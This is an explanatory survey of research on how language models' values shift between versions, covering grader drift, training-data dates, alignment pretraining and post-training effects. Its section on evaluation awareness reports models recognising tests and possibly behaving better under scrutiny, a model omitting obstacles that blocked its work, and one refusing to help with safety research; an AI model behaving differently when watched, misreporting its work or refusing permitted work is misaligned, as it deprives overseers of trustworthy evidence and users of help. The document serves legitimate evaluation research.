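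A constant error of that sort would cancel out when comparing two versions. A change of grader would not. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such changes by having old and new versions of a grader score the same research proposals with the same instructions:

| Change of grader | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Pairs of proposals tied |
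|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly noise | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its top 30% replaced 59% of the old selection, not far from the 70% that random choice would have replaced. Yet the model wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked to list defects instead of giving a score, it could still tell sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores but made no difference to the old version. On a set of code reviews, the new version's scores did not bunch together at all. A researcher could therefore find this grader satisfactory on one kind of material and be badly misled by it on another.

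Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which a new grader can fail. A change of *origin* moves all scores up or down but keeps their order, so recalibrating can correct it. A change of *order* means the grader weighs the criteria differently, so the researcher has to score the old material again. A loss of *resolution* means the grader no longer separates good from bad, and nobody should use it for that task. Qwen mainly changed in origin, while Mistral lost resolution. Researchers cannot tell the three apart from an average score. Gemma's average barely moved on the proposals, but more than a third of its top selection changed. Some of that turnover would occur between two runs of an unchanged grader.

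The two graders' scores might differ only because the models have different factual knowledge. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts in the same format had a similar effect.

Guo found much larger shifts in a study of peer review. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and by 53 points between two Gemini versions on 60 submissions. The two Opus versions still differed by 79 points on a smaller sample when they were told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers.

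To locate the cause, Guo removed all the ratings from the written reviews and had each version rate both its own critiques and the other's, without seeing the papers. This splits the fall into three parts, in percentage points:

| Source of the change | Opus | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The newer version writes a different critique | −35 | −51 |
| The newer version rates the same critique differently | +14 | +1 |
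| The newer version adds less to what its own critique would earn | −30 | −21 |
| Total for these papers | −51 | −71 |

For example, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of one set of papers in its own reviews, but only 36% when it later rated its own critiques of those papers. Something other than the written criticism had raised its verdicts, and this effect was much smaller in Opus 5.5.

Much of Opus 5.5's apparent harshness came from finding more to criticise. After Guo had all the critiques rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. In a check by a third model, the papers' text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. A newer grader of political answers might similarly detect slanted phrasing that an older one missed. That change in the grader would make the models under test appear more biased than their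 predecessors.

Reporting how well a grader agrees with humans does not solve the problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays. The models' scores all correlated about equally well with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. All five version changes in the study altered severity, by as much as 133 points. Changing the version between two cohorts of students created an apparent decline of 133 points, which almost disappeared when Sunkavalli calibrated both versions against human-marked essays.

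### Deciding whether the system or the grader drifted

Suppose a team monitors a chatbot continuously and its scores begin to fall. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, gives a statistical method for deciding whether the chatbot or the grader has changed. It uses *anchors*, which are stored answers that humans scored before the monitoring began. The chatbot cannot affect these, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. The method works as follows:

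1. At regular intervals, the current grader scores a randomly chosen anchor. With scores from 0 to 1, the gap between the grader's score y and the human score h becomes g = (y − h + 1) / 2, which is 0.5 when they agree.
2. Before monitoring starts, the team calculates the average gap, q, for the original grader on all the anchors.
3. The method then bets, in effect, that the grader has become harsher. It starts with a stake of 1 and after each anchor multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g), where λ is the size of the bet. A second account bets that the grader has become more lenient.
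4. If either account grows large enough, the anchor alarm goes off. A separate alarm, built on the same principle, watches the scores of the chatbot's new answers.
5. If the anchor alarm goes off alone, or no later than a fixed number of answers after the chatbot alarm, the verdict is that the grader changed. If only the chatbot alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes too late, the verdict is that the chatbot changed.

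The bets prevent false alarms from piling up when someone checks the results every day. The method fixes λ before it sees the next score, so if the grader hasn't changed, each multiplication leaves the stake the same on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 40 to at most 1 in 40. With two accounts, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary significance test repeated after each new score lacks this protection, and in Li's experiments it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

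The timing in the last step can change the verdict. Suppose q is 0.5 and a new grader scores every anchor 0.2 lower, so g falls to 0.4. With λ set at 1, the stake grows by a factor of 1.1 per anchor and passes 40 after 39 anchors. If the grader scores one anchor for every ten new answers, this takes 390 answers. The harsher grader also lowers the chatbot's scores and may set off the chatbot alarm after 50 answers. With a window of 300 answers, the method would then stop waiting after 350 answers and wrongly attribute the change to the chatbot. More frequent anchors or a longer window would prevent the error.

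Li tested the method on two real changes. When one Gemini model replaced another as the grader, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. When the grader received stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset, where the stricter instructions had a larger effect.

If the chatbot and the grader change together, the method attributes the shift to the grader, so the team must fix the grader before learning anything about the chatbot. The anchors must also resemble the answers the grader now receives. Zhang and Yang's new Gemma grader was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one on their constructed anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals. In a study of values, blunt answers collected from older models as anchors might not show how a new grader treats the hedged answers of newer models.

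### Models that recognise a test

A test can also lose its meaning because the model under test has learned to recognise it. This is *evaluation awareness*, and it matters most for tests of misbehaviour. If p is the share of test cases in which the model realises that it is in a test, then

measured rate = p × (rate when it realises) + (1 − p) × (rate when it doesn't)

A model might misbehave in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises 20% of the test cases as tests, its measured rate is 8.4%. If the next version recognises 70% but is otherwise the same, its measured rate is 4.4%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had nearly halved, but ordinary users, whose requests rarely look like tests, would see no improvement.

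This explanation holds only if newer versions recognise more tests and behave differently when they recognise one. There is much more evidence on the first point than on the second.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research, while another model simulated the user and the computer tools. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%. With reasoning, the figures rose to 36.3% and 17.1%.

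Opus 4.5 therefore seems less aware of tests, but when asked, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling test transcripts from real ones. Whether a model mentions being tested is thus a poor guide to whether it can recognise a test. The institute had also built more realistic software for these tests, and Sonnet 4.5 judged the resulting transcripts less test-like than those from the standard version 74% of the time. However, better software cannot disguise the task itself, since few real users give a model the chance to sabotage safety research.

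*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured stated and unstated awareness of being tested in six open models. A simple statistical reading of each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones clearly better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. In two models with published intermediate versions, the internal distinction existed after pretraining and became clearer with supervised fine-tuning, which also made the models mention tests more often. A change in post-training can therefore change both a model's values and how it reacts to a test.

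None of this shows how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The institute found no sabotage by any model, so it couldn't compare misbehaviour between suspicious and unsuspicious cases. Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research. With reasoning turned on, it mentioned tests more but refused about as often. That is weak evidence against a large effect, because reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to mention suspicions it already had. Heidari and colleagues used a grader to identify answers in which a model openly adapted its strategy to the test, and found them in at most 0.2% of cases. However, these were fairly small models on a test of honesty, and a model could adapt without mentioning it.

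If the two underlying rates in the formula stay the same, the measured rate cannot change by more than p does. So awareness alone could not reduce measured misbehaviour from 40% to 10% unless the share of tests that the model recognised had risen by at least 30 points. But where misbehaviour is already rare, a small rise in awareness could account for the whole improvement.

Developers' latest reports have this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, its report on the model's safety tests. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found more evaluation awareness in that model. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability,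 and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on awareness.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The drop in improper actions could be a real improvement or a product of greater awareness. The failures to mention obstacles are harder to attribute to awareness, since we would normally expect a model that recognises a test to behave better.

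### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call the condition that fails in all these cases *measurement invariance*. A test meets it if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group or version compared. Formally, two versions with the same underlying tendency must have the same chance of getting each score:

P(score | tendency, version) = P(score | tendency)

A change in answers shows a change in values only if the test measures the same thing each time. The debate over whether Europeans' answers about rising prices reflected their values or the inflation rate was about this condition. With language models, the condition fails if one version declines controversial questions and another answers them, if a new grader is stricter, or if one version detects a test that its predecessor treated as ordinary work.

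Using the same questions and grader for every version rules out a prompt-era effect, but it does not guarantee invariance. If two versions have the same opinions but one agrees less readily with printed statements, they will still score differently. By the definitions used so far, that difference is a generation effect or a training-date effect, even though it isn't a change in values.

A trend line cannot show whether invariance has failed. Suppose a model's underlying tendency is 40, 46 and 52 in three successive versions, but the third version is scored by a new grader that marks everything 6 points lower. The recorded scores are 40, 46 and 46. If the new grader instead halved each score's distance from 40, the third score would be 40 + 12/2, which is also 46. The scores would be the same again if the grader had not changed and the model's values had stopped changing after the second version.

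The difference matters when the researcher tries to correct the scores. If a fourth version has a tendency of 58, the first grader gives it 52 and the second gives it 49. Adding 6 points back gives the correct 58 for the first grader, but 55 for the second.

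## What does the date of the training data do to a model's values?

Suppose a developer builds the same model twice, once on text that runs to the end of 2025 and once on text that runs to the end of 2026. The extra year brings several changes at once:

- *New events.* The second model's data may include the results of a policy that the first model's data only describes as a proposal.
- *Changed opinion.* People writing about immigration or abortion may have moved in one direction.
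- *A different mix of sources.* One forum may have shut out the developer's crawler, while a publisher has licensed its archive.
- *More machine-written text.* Chatbots wrote some of the newer web pages.
- *More text about AI.* News reports, fiction and research papers describe how AI systems behave, and a model may pick up expectations about its own behaviour from them.

A date is only a stand-in for changes like these, as it was for the survey researchers. If the changes are small and don't interact, we can write the training-date effect as a sum over them:

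training-date effect ≈ sum of (change in the component between the two dates) × (effect of the component on the score)

Each term has two factors, and most studies measure only one. Large terms with opposite signs can also cancel, so a training-date effect of zero wouldn't prove that the newer text made no difference.

Toxic language is a rare case with some evidence on both factors. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that automatic classifiers rated more recent web text as less toxic but also lower in quality. When they trained models on filtered text, removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic language, while removing low-quality documents made them produce more. Together, these results suggest that a model trained on newer web text would be somewhat less toxic, both because the text is less toxic and because it is lower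 in quality. But a developer who also tightened the quality filter, which is a change of build, could cancel the effect.

### When does the training data really end?

A model's stated training cutoff gives the date of its latest training text but not how much of the text is recent. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low value means the text is close to what the model was trained on. *Dated Data* (2024) uses perplexity to estimate an *effective cutoff* by taking documents that exist in many dated versions, such as Wikipedia articles, and finding the month whose versions the model predicts best.

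For models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, the estimate exactly matched the date of the collection's copy of Wikipedia. It was much too early for models trained on many snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Newer snapshots still contain old pages, and developers don't remove all the duplicates.

The 2026 paper *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* uses grammar instead. Its authors give a model the words "In 1960 there" and compare the probabilities of past forms ("was", "were") with those of present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). They repeat this for other years, and the first year in which the present and future forms win is the "associative current year". These are some of the results:

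| Model | Stated cutoff | Perplexity estimate | Verb-tense estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across all 13 models, the perplexity estimates differ from the stated cutoffs by an average of 2.71 years, about three times as much as the verb-tense estimates. The paper treats this difference as error, which is correct if the goal is to find the last date in the data. But someone who studies values may care more about the typical date of the text than the last date. Llama 3.1's stated cutoff is at least nine months later than OLMo-7B's, but its perplexity estimate is at least nine months earlier, so it isn't clear which model has the newer data in the sense that matters for values.

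The verb-tense method also has limits. A version that adds the month to the prompt gave a date of January 2029 for OLMo2-7B. The method also needs the probabilities of individual words, which some commercial models don't return.

Many models also have several partial cutoffs, which correspond to different phases of training, as *LLMLagBench* found. The developers of OLMo2 trained it first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, better one. At the switch, the verb-tense year jumped from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Text that comes late in training seems to influence a model more than its volume would suggest.

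The same experiments help explain why a model's answers about its dates are unreliable. Before post-training, the OLMo2 models gave different years for different prompts, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, they always gave 2023. A system prompt naming another year changed the stated year in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by the model's verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model's answer about the date therefore mostly reflects its post-training and its instructions.

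### Models trained on text from different years

Longpre and colleagues varied the dates of the training text in part of their 2023 study of 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They rebuilt a standard web collection from Common Crawl snapshots of different years, trained a model on each version, and fine-tuned the models on five tasks with dated examples. Performance fell when the test examples came from before or after the pretraining text. Substantial fine-tuning didn't remove the deficit, which was worse in larger models.

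The study measured task performance rather than values. One of its five tasks concerned political affiliation, but it tested whether a model could label text correctly, not which side the model took. The study is still relevant here because the date of the pretraining text affected performance in a way that later training did not undo.

The 26 yearly ChronoGPT models offer more dates to compare, but the later models have had more training as well as newer text. According to *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), each model after the first continues from the previous year's. The 1999 model started from a collection of 7 billion tokens, and the later ones added 65 billion more between them. The team also began adding Common Crawl pages in 2013, and the models' predictions improved markedly.

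If somebody gave all 26 models a values questionnaire and the scores rose steadily, the cause could be the changing times or more training. A jump in 2013 would more likely come from the new source than from that year's events. Training each model from scratch, as with SciTBERT, rules out the effect of added training but not that of a new source. He et al. tested language understanding and the prediction of share prices from news, so they didn't measure values either.

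Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing how the date of training data affects a model's politics, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They then split each collection at 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, and trained separate copies on the earlier and later text. Each copy answered the Political Compass propositions.

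In most cases, the copy trained on later text ended up further from the political centre. Feng and colleagues think the models picked up the growing polarisation of American politics. One exception was RoBERTa, which moved left on economics when trained on later posts from right-leaning parts of Reddit. This may reflect anti-establishment feeling there.

This result makes it hard to predict what newer text would do to an ordinary chatbot. If left-leaning sources move left and right-leaning sources move right, a model trained on both could stay where it was or shift toward whichever side supplied more of the text.

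The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because even the copies trained on "pre-Trump" text started from weights shaped by later text. According to Longpre and colleagues, the original data for both RoBERTa and GPT-2 ran to 2019. The experiment therefore varied the date of the text each copy was trained on last, not the cutoff of all its training data. Varying the cutoff might have had a larger effect.

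The source of the training data could matter more than its date. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10, although most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news text by 0.64. A developer who added more forum posts while extending the training cutoff could cause a political shift that had little to do with the later cutoff.

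### Models that stop before 1913 or 1930

The effects of newer training text may be hard to detect over a few years, but they should be obvious over a century. Asking a modern model to imitate the past doesn't work well enough to show this. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Even when GPT-4o had 20 examples to copy, a model trained to date text classified most of its prose as twenty-first-century writing. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period closely.

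Several teams have now trained larger historical models. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from library books. Post-training was particularly difficult because modern example answers would introduce modern attitudes, so the team built the answers almost entirely from words in the historical documents. They tested the model's general ability and its knowledge of 2,344 historical events.

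Another model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930, or just before it. Luo and colleagues report that it can nevertheless identify the American president in 1936, so some later text must have slipped in. Talkie also has a counterpart of the same size trained on web text, which makes a rare matched pair. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested both on questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930:

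| Type of question | Talkie, historical text | Talkie, web text |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period passages | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Choosing a passage that fits a period and viewpoint | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The training text clearly affects how well a model represents the period. But the two models differ in their sources as well as their dates, since one was trained on books, newspapers and other printed documents and the other on web pages. The questions also test style, knowledge and reasoning, and a model could recognise what a colonial official would have written in 1882 without sharing the official's opinions.

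In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values by collecting moral judgments from Talkie and GPT-5.5 on 12 subjects from old opinion surveys. One was whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paid job when her husband can support the household. The researchers sampled several answers to each item, discarded those that were unclear or hard to guess, and favoured the position the model took most often.

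Yakura and colleagues used these answers in an experiment on people. Each of 240 participants tried to predict the judgments of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who predicted Talkie's judgments lowered their rating of how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind and honest, from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. The rating hardly changed among those who predicted GPT-5.5's. The experiment therefore measured what living people believe about the past, and the chosen answers are not a value score for either model. Yakura and colleagues add that no available model differs from Talkie only in its training cutoff.

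There are also anecdotes about prejudice. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a family of models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Two of them received a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, and the smaller one produced a standard antisemitic stereotype of the time. Given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger one produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that a model trained on old Classical Chinese texts reproduces their views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

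A model trained only on nineteenth-century text would very likely express nineteenth-century attitudes. That is good reason to believe that the date of the training data affects a model's values, but we can't infer from it how large the effect is over the five months between two versions of Claude.

### Text about AI

The best evidence that one component can change a model's behaviour concerns text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the material about AI systems. Each base model was trained on about 550 billion tokens. There were four main versions:

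1. The *unfiltered* model received ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
2. For the *filtered* model, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents.
3. A third model received the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AIs that behave badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
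4. A fourth received the same amount of artificial text about AIs that face similar temptations and behave well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

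| Base model | Situations covered by the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% could be partly because the documents described the right choice in situations similar to those in the test. The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-back questions is therefore more impressive. By contrast, the harm from the negative documents didn't spread to those questions at all.

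Language models wrote both sets of artificial documents, so the share of machine-written text was about the same in the third and fourth models, but their results were very different. At least on this test, the content of the machine-written text matters much more than the amount.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the positive documents. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25, but was still large. The model with the negative documents now did better than the unfiltered one, perhaps because post-training could more easily suppress bad behaviour that the model was familiar with. A component of the training data can therefore change the score in one direction before post-training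 and in the other afterwards.

The models were small and answered two-choice questions, and the team could afford only one training run of each. Their post-training was also simpler than what leading developers use. Still, the study is a real experiment on pretraining data, and its main effect is too large to dismiss as noise.

Tice and colleagues measured how training on text about AI affects a model's misalignment score, but not how that text changes with the training date. To show a training-date effect, we also need to know that newer text contains more about AI, or describes AI differently, after the developer has filtered it. The amount of writing about AI has surely grown, but its tone matters more. In their experiment, one percentage point of negative documents raised the misalignment score by 6 points, and one percentage point of positive documents lowered it by 36.

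If the effects were proportional, an extra tenth of a percentage point of each kind of document would raise the score by 0.6 points and lower it by 3.6, a net improvement of 3 points. Models trained on data from a year of alarming headlines could then behave better, if that year also produced enough stories of AIs behaving well. These numbers are only an illustration, because ordinary web pages would probably have weaker effects than documents written to match the test.

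The effect also depends on when in training the text appears. When the team added the positive documents only in the last 1% of base training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. When they spread about ten times as many documents over all of training, it did so 13.2% of the time. A developer who saves the newest text for the end of training may therefore get a larger training-date effect than one who mixes it in from the start. If so, the date and the build interact, and no single number describes the effect of a later cutoff.

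### The political content of training data

For political scores, the relevant part of the training data is its political content. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six datasets used to train three open model families, and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratios ranged from 1.66 to 6.29 to one, and the highest were in the post-training data.

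The team also measured support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration, in both the documents and the models' answers. The two were strongly correlated, with an average coefficient of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

The models probably took their politics from their data to some extent. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, left-leaning text generally moved models left and right-leaning text moved them right. The correlations between models' positions and their training data add less evidence than they seem to, because each is based on only eight policies. The four pretraining collections also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's positions would probably match a collection it was never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe their finding as an association, not a cause.

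The collections come from different years but lean the same way on all eight policies. If the political lean of web text changes that slowly, a few months of newer text are unlikely to reverse a model's position on any of these policies.

The size of the lean does differ:

| Pretraining collection | Model family | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, data to 2020 | 2.55 |
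| RefinedWeb | Falcon, data to early 2023 | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, released in 2025 | 1.77 |

The newer the collection, the less it leaned to the left. If this trend is real, it could help explain the slow rightward movement that *Changing Tunes* reported in models from several companies. But there are only three collections, and different teams assembled them from different sources. Ceron and colleagues link some of the differences in the strength of policy positions to how heavily each team chose to curate its text. Measuring the trend properly would require sampling the same sources in the same way for each year.

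### Separating a cutoff from a model

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) partly worked around the problem that each model has only one cutoff by holding the models fixed and using the dates of the texts the models judged.

With identical prompts, seven models from seven developers rated transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls from 2024 on 13 measures, including how positive the managers sounded and how clearly they answered analysts' questions. The calls were from large American companies. The models often disagreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

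Their different cutoffs were a possible reason. A model whose training data included news coverage of a call, or the share price afterwards, might use that knowledge in its rating. The cutoffs compare with the 2024 calls as follows:

| Developer | Cutoff | Calls that could be in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2023 | None |
| OpenAI and Mistral | October 2023 | None |
| Meta | December 2023 | None |
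| Alibaba (Qwen) | June 2024 | 970 of 1,946 |
| DeepSeek | July 2024 | 1,242 of 1,946 |
| Google | Early 2025 | All |

A first check compared pairs of models. If cutoffs caused the disagreement, models with similar cutoffs should have agreed more. Across the 21 pairs, the correlation between the gap in cutoffs and agreement was zero. The OpenAI and Mistral models, which share a cutoff, had a correlation of 0.62, but each agreed about as well with Google's model, whose cutoff is 15 months later, as with the other.

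That check still compares different models. The main test uses Qwen and DeepSeek, whose cutoffs fall in the middle of the year. For each of them, the same weights rated some calls from before the cutoff and others from after it, so no difference in build can explain a change at that point. But calls late in the year might differ from earlier ones for reasons that affect every model. The other five models show how large such changes are, because none of them crosses its own cutoff during 2024. The calculation, known as *difference-in-differences*, is

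cutoff effect = (change in the crossing model) − (change in the control models)

Boustanifar and Mansouri measured how far each model's rating lay from the average of the other models' ratings. DeepSeek's distance rose from 0.457 before its cutoff to 0.485 after it. When they removed the changes common to all the models, an increase of 0.020 remained, about 4% of the average distance. For Qwen, the estimate was −0.005, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

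DeepSeek's small increase is statistically significant, but it does not fit the pattern expected from leaked knowledge. The increase was largest for ratings of corporate culture, where there is no later outcome to remember, and absent for ratings of how positive the managers sounded, where knowing the share price should help most.

The researchers also tested that last point directly. If DeepSeek had used its knowledge of the market's reaction, the correlation between its tone ratings and the share-price movement should have fallen for calls after the cutoff. Instead it rose from 0.17 to 0.27, exactly as it did in the control models.

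This convincingly answers a narrow question. The models rated the content of a transcript they could read in full, rather than expressing values of their own. Knowledge of later events might affect the answer much more if a model were asked whether a new law is fair.

The design also covers only one component of a training-date effect, the new events. Suppose that text from the first half of 2024 had made DeepSeek more suspicious of managers in general. Because the same weights rated every call, that suspicion would have lowered ratings equally on both sides of the cutoff, and the subtraction would have removed it. A study of values with the same design could show whether a model judges events differently when its training data covers them, but not whether its general outlook has changed, which is what most people mean when they say that a newer model's values have shifted.

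## What is passed down from version to version, and what does post-training change?

Developers seldom build a new version entirely from scratch. They may start from weights they already have, reuse old training examples, or get an earlier model to write new ones. Each of these can carry old values into a new version.

### Routes of inheritance

Values pass most directly from one version to the next through a shared base model. If a developer runs new post-training on pretrained weights it has used before, the new version starts with the same leanings as the old one. Developers can also reuse preference data. A model whose pretraining text ends in 2026 could still be trained on rankings that reflect people's judgments in 2023, so a later cutoff doesn't mean all the training data is newer.

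*Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, on the answers of another, the *teacher*. An earlier version can be the teacher, or it can grade the new version's answers during preference optimisation. Successive versions may also share a written specification, such as the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. If raters and grading models follow the same document for both versions, the two can end up alike without sharing any weights or training examples.

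Outsiders can observe only some of this:

| Route | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Same base model | The weights, if the developer releases them; otherwise only hints, such as matching cutoffs |
| Reused preference data | Nothing, unless the developer publishes or describes the data |
| Answers from an earlier version | Sometimes the teacher's characteristic phrasing |
| Grading by an earlier version | Usually nothing |
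| Shared specification | The published text, but not how raters and graders apply it |

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that small student models trained on answers from known teachers reproduced their teachers' habitual phrasing. About ten characteristic patterns per candidate teacher were enough to identify the true one, while longer lists began to include patterns that many models share. The method works only if the true teacher is among the candidates, so it would not identify a model that a company uses only internally.

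### Measuring values during post-training

Bhatia and colleagues followed values through each stage of post-training. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. During fine-tuning they saved a copy of the weights every 100 or 500 steps and scored each copy on the same 550 questions. For each topic and stance, they calculated two quantities:

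drift magnitude = score at the end of the stage − score at the start

drift time = steps until the score comes close to its highest or lowest point ÷ total steps

The two fine-tuning datasets were WildChat, which contains real people's conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, whose instructions and answers came mostly from an older OpenAI model. The 0.38 rise in neutral answers on immigration, mentioned at the beginning, came from fine-tuning on WildChat. The score was close to its peak after 9% of the training.

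Much of the difference comes from the examples in the datasets. When the team classified the relevant examples by stance, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The team then checked 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, and 62% were refusals. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Llama had therefore picked up refusals from another company's model, through a dataset that nobody designed to teach values.

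The next stage was preference optimisation, for which the team compared three methods:

- *PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) uses a reward model, and penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point.
- *DPO* (direct preference optimisation) has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as a reference.
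- *SimPO* (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference to the starting model and mostly stops pushing once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they report that training on two widely used preference datasets caused little or no change in values. On climate action, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 change with Alpaca on immigration. But most of the other changes they list for abortion, immigration and climate were much smaller.

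The reason seems to be that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position. The team measured the difference in position, or *value gap*, as the distance between the two answers' probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition. For example, if one answer scores (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the other (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the gap is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Two answers that take opposite positions, at (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), have a gap of about 1.27. Most of the ordinary pairs differed in wording, tone or length, so training on them would do little to change a model's position.

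To test this explanation, the team had a language model write two opposing answers to each of 9,453 prompts. In one experiment the supportive answer always won, and in the other the opposing answer did. These are the changes for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat:

| Topic | Method | Rise in support when supportive answers win | Rise in opposition when opposing answers win |
|---|---|---|---|
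| Immigration | PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Immigration | DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | PPO | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | 0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values greatly if the data contain a real disagreement and the method allows it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. They also conclude that DPO strengthens positions the model already favours and only partly reverses others. That conclusion fits the results on immigration better than those on abortion, where the model began mostly neutral and moved almost equally far in either direction.

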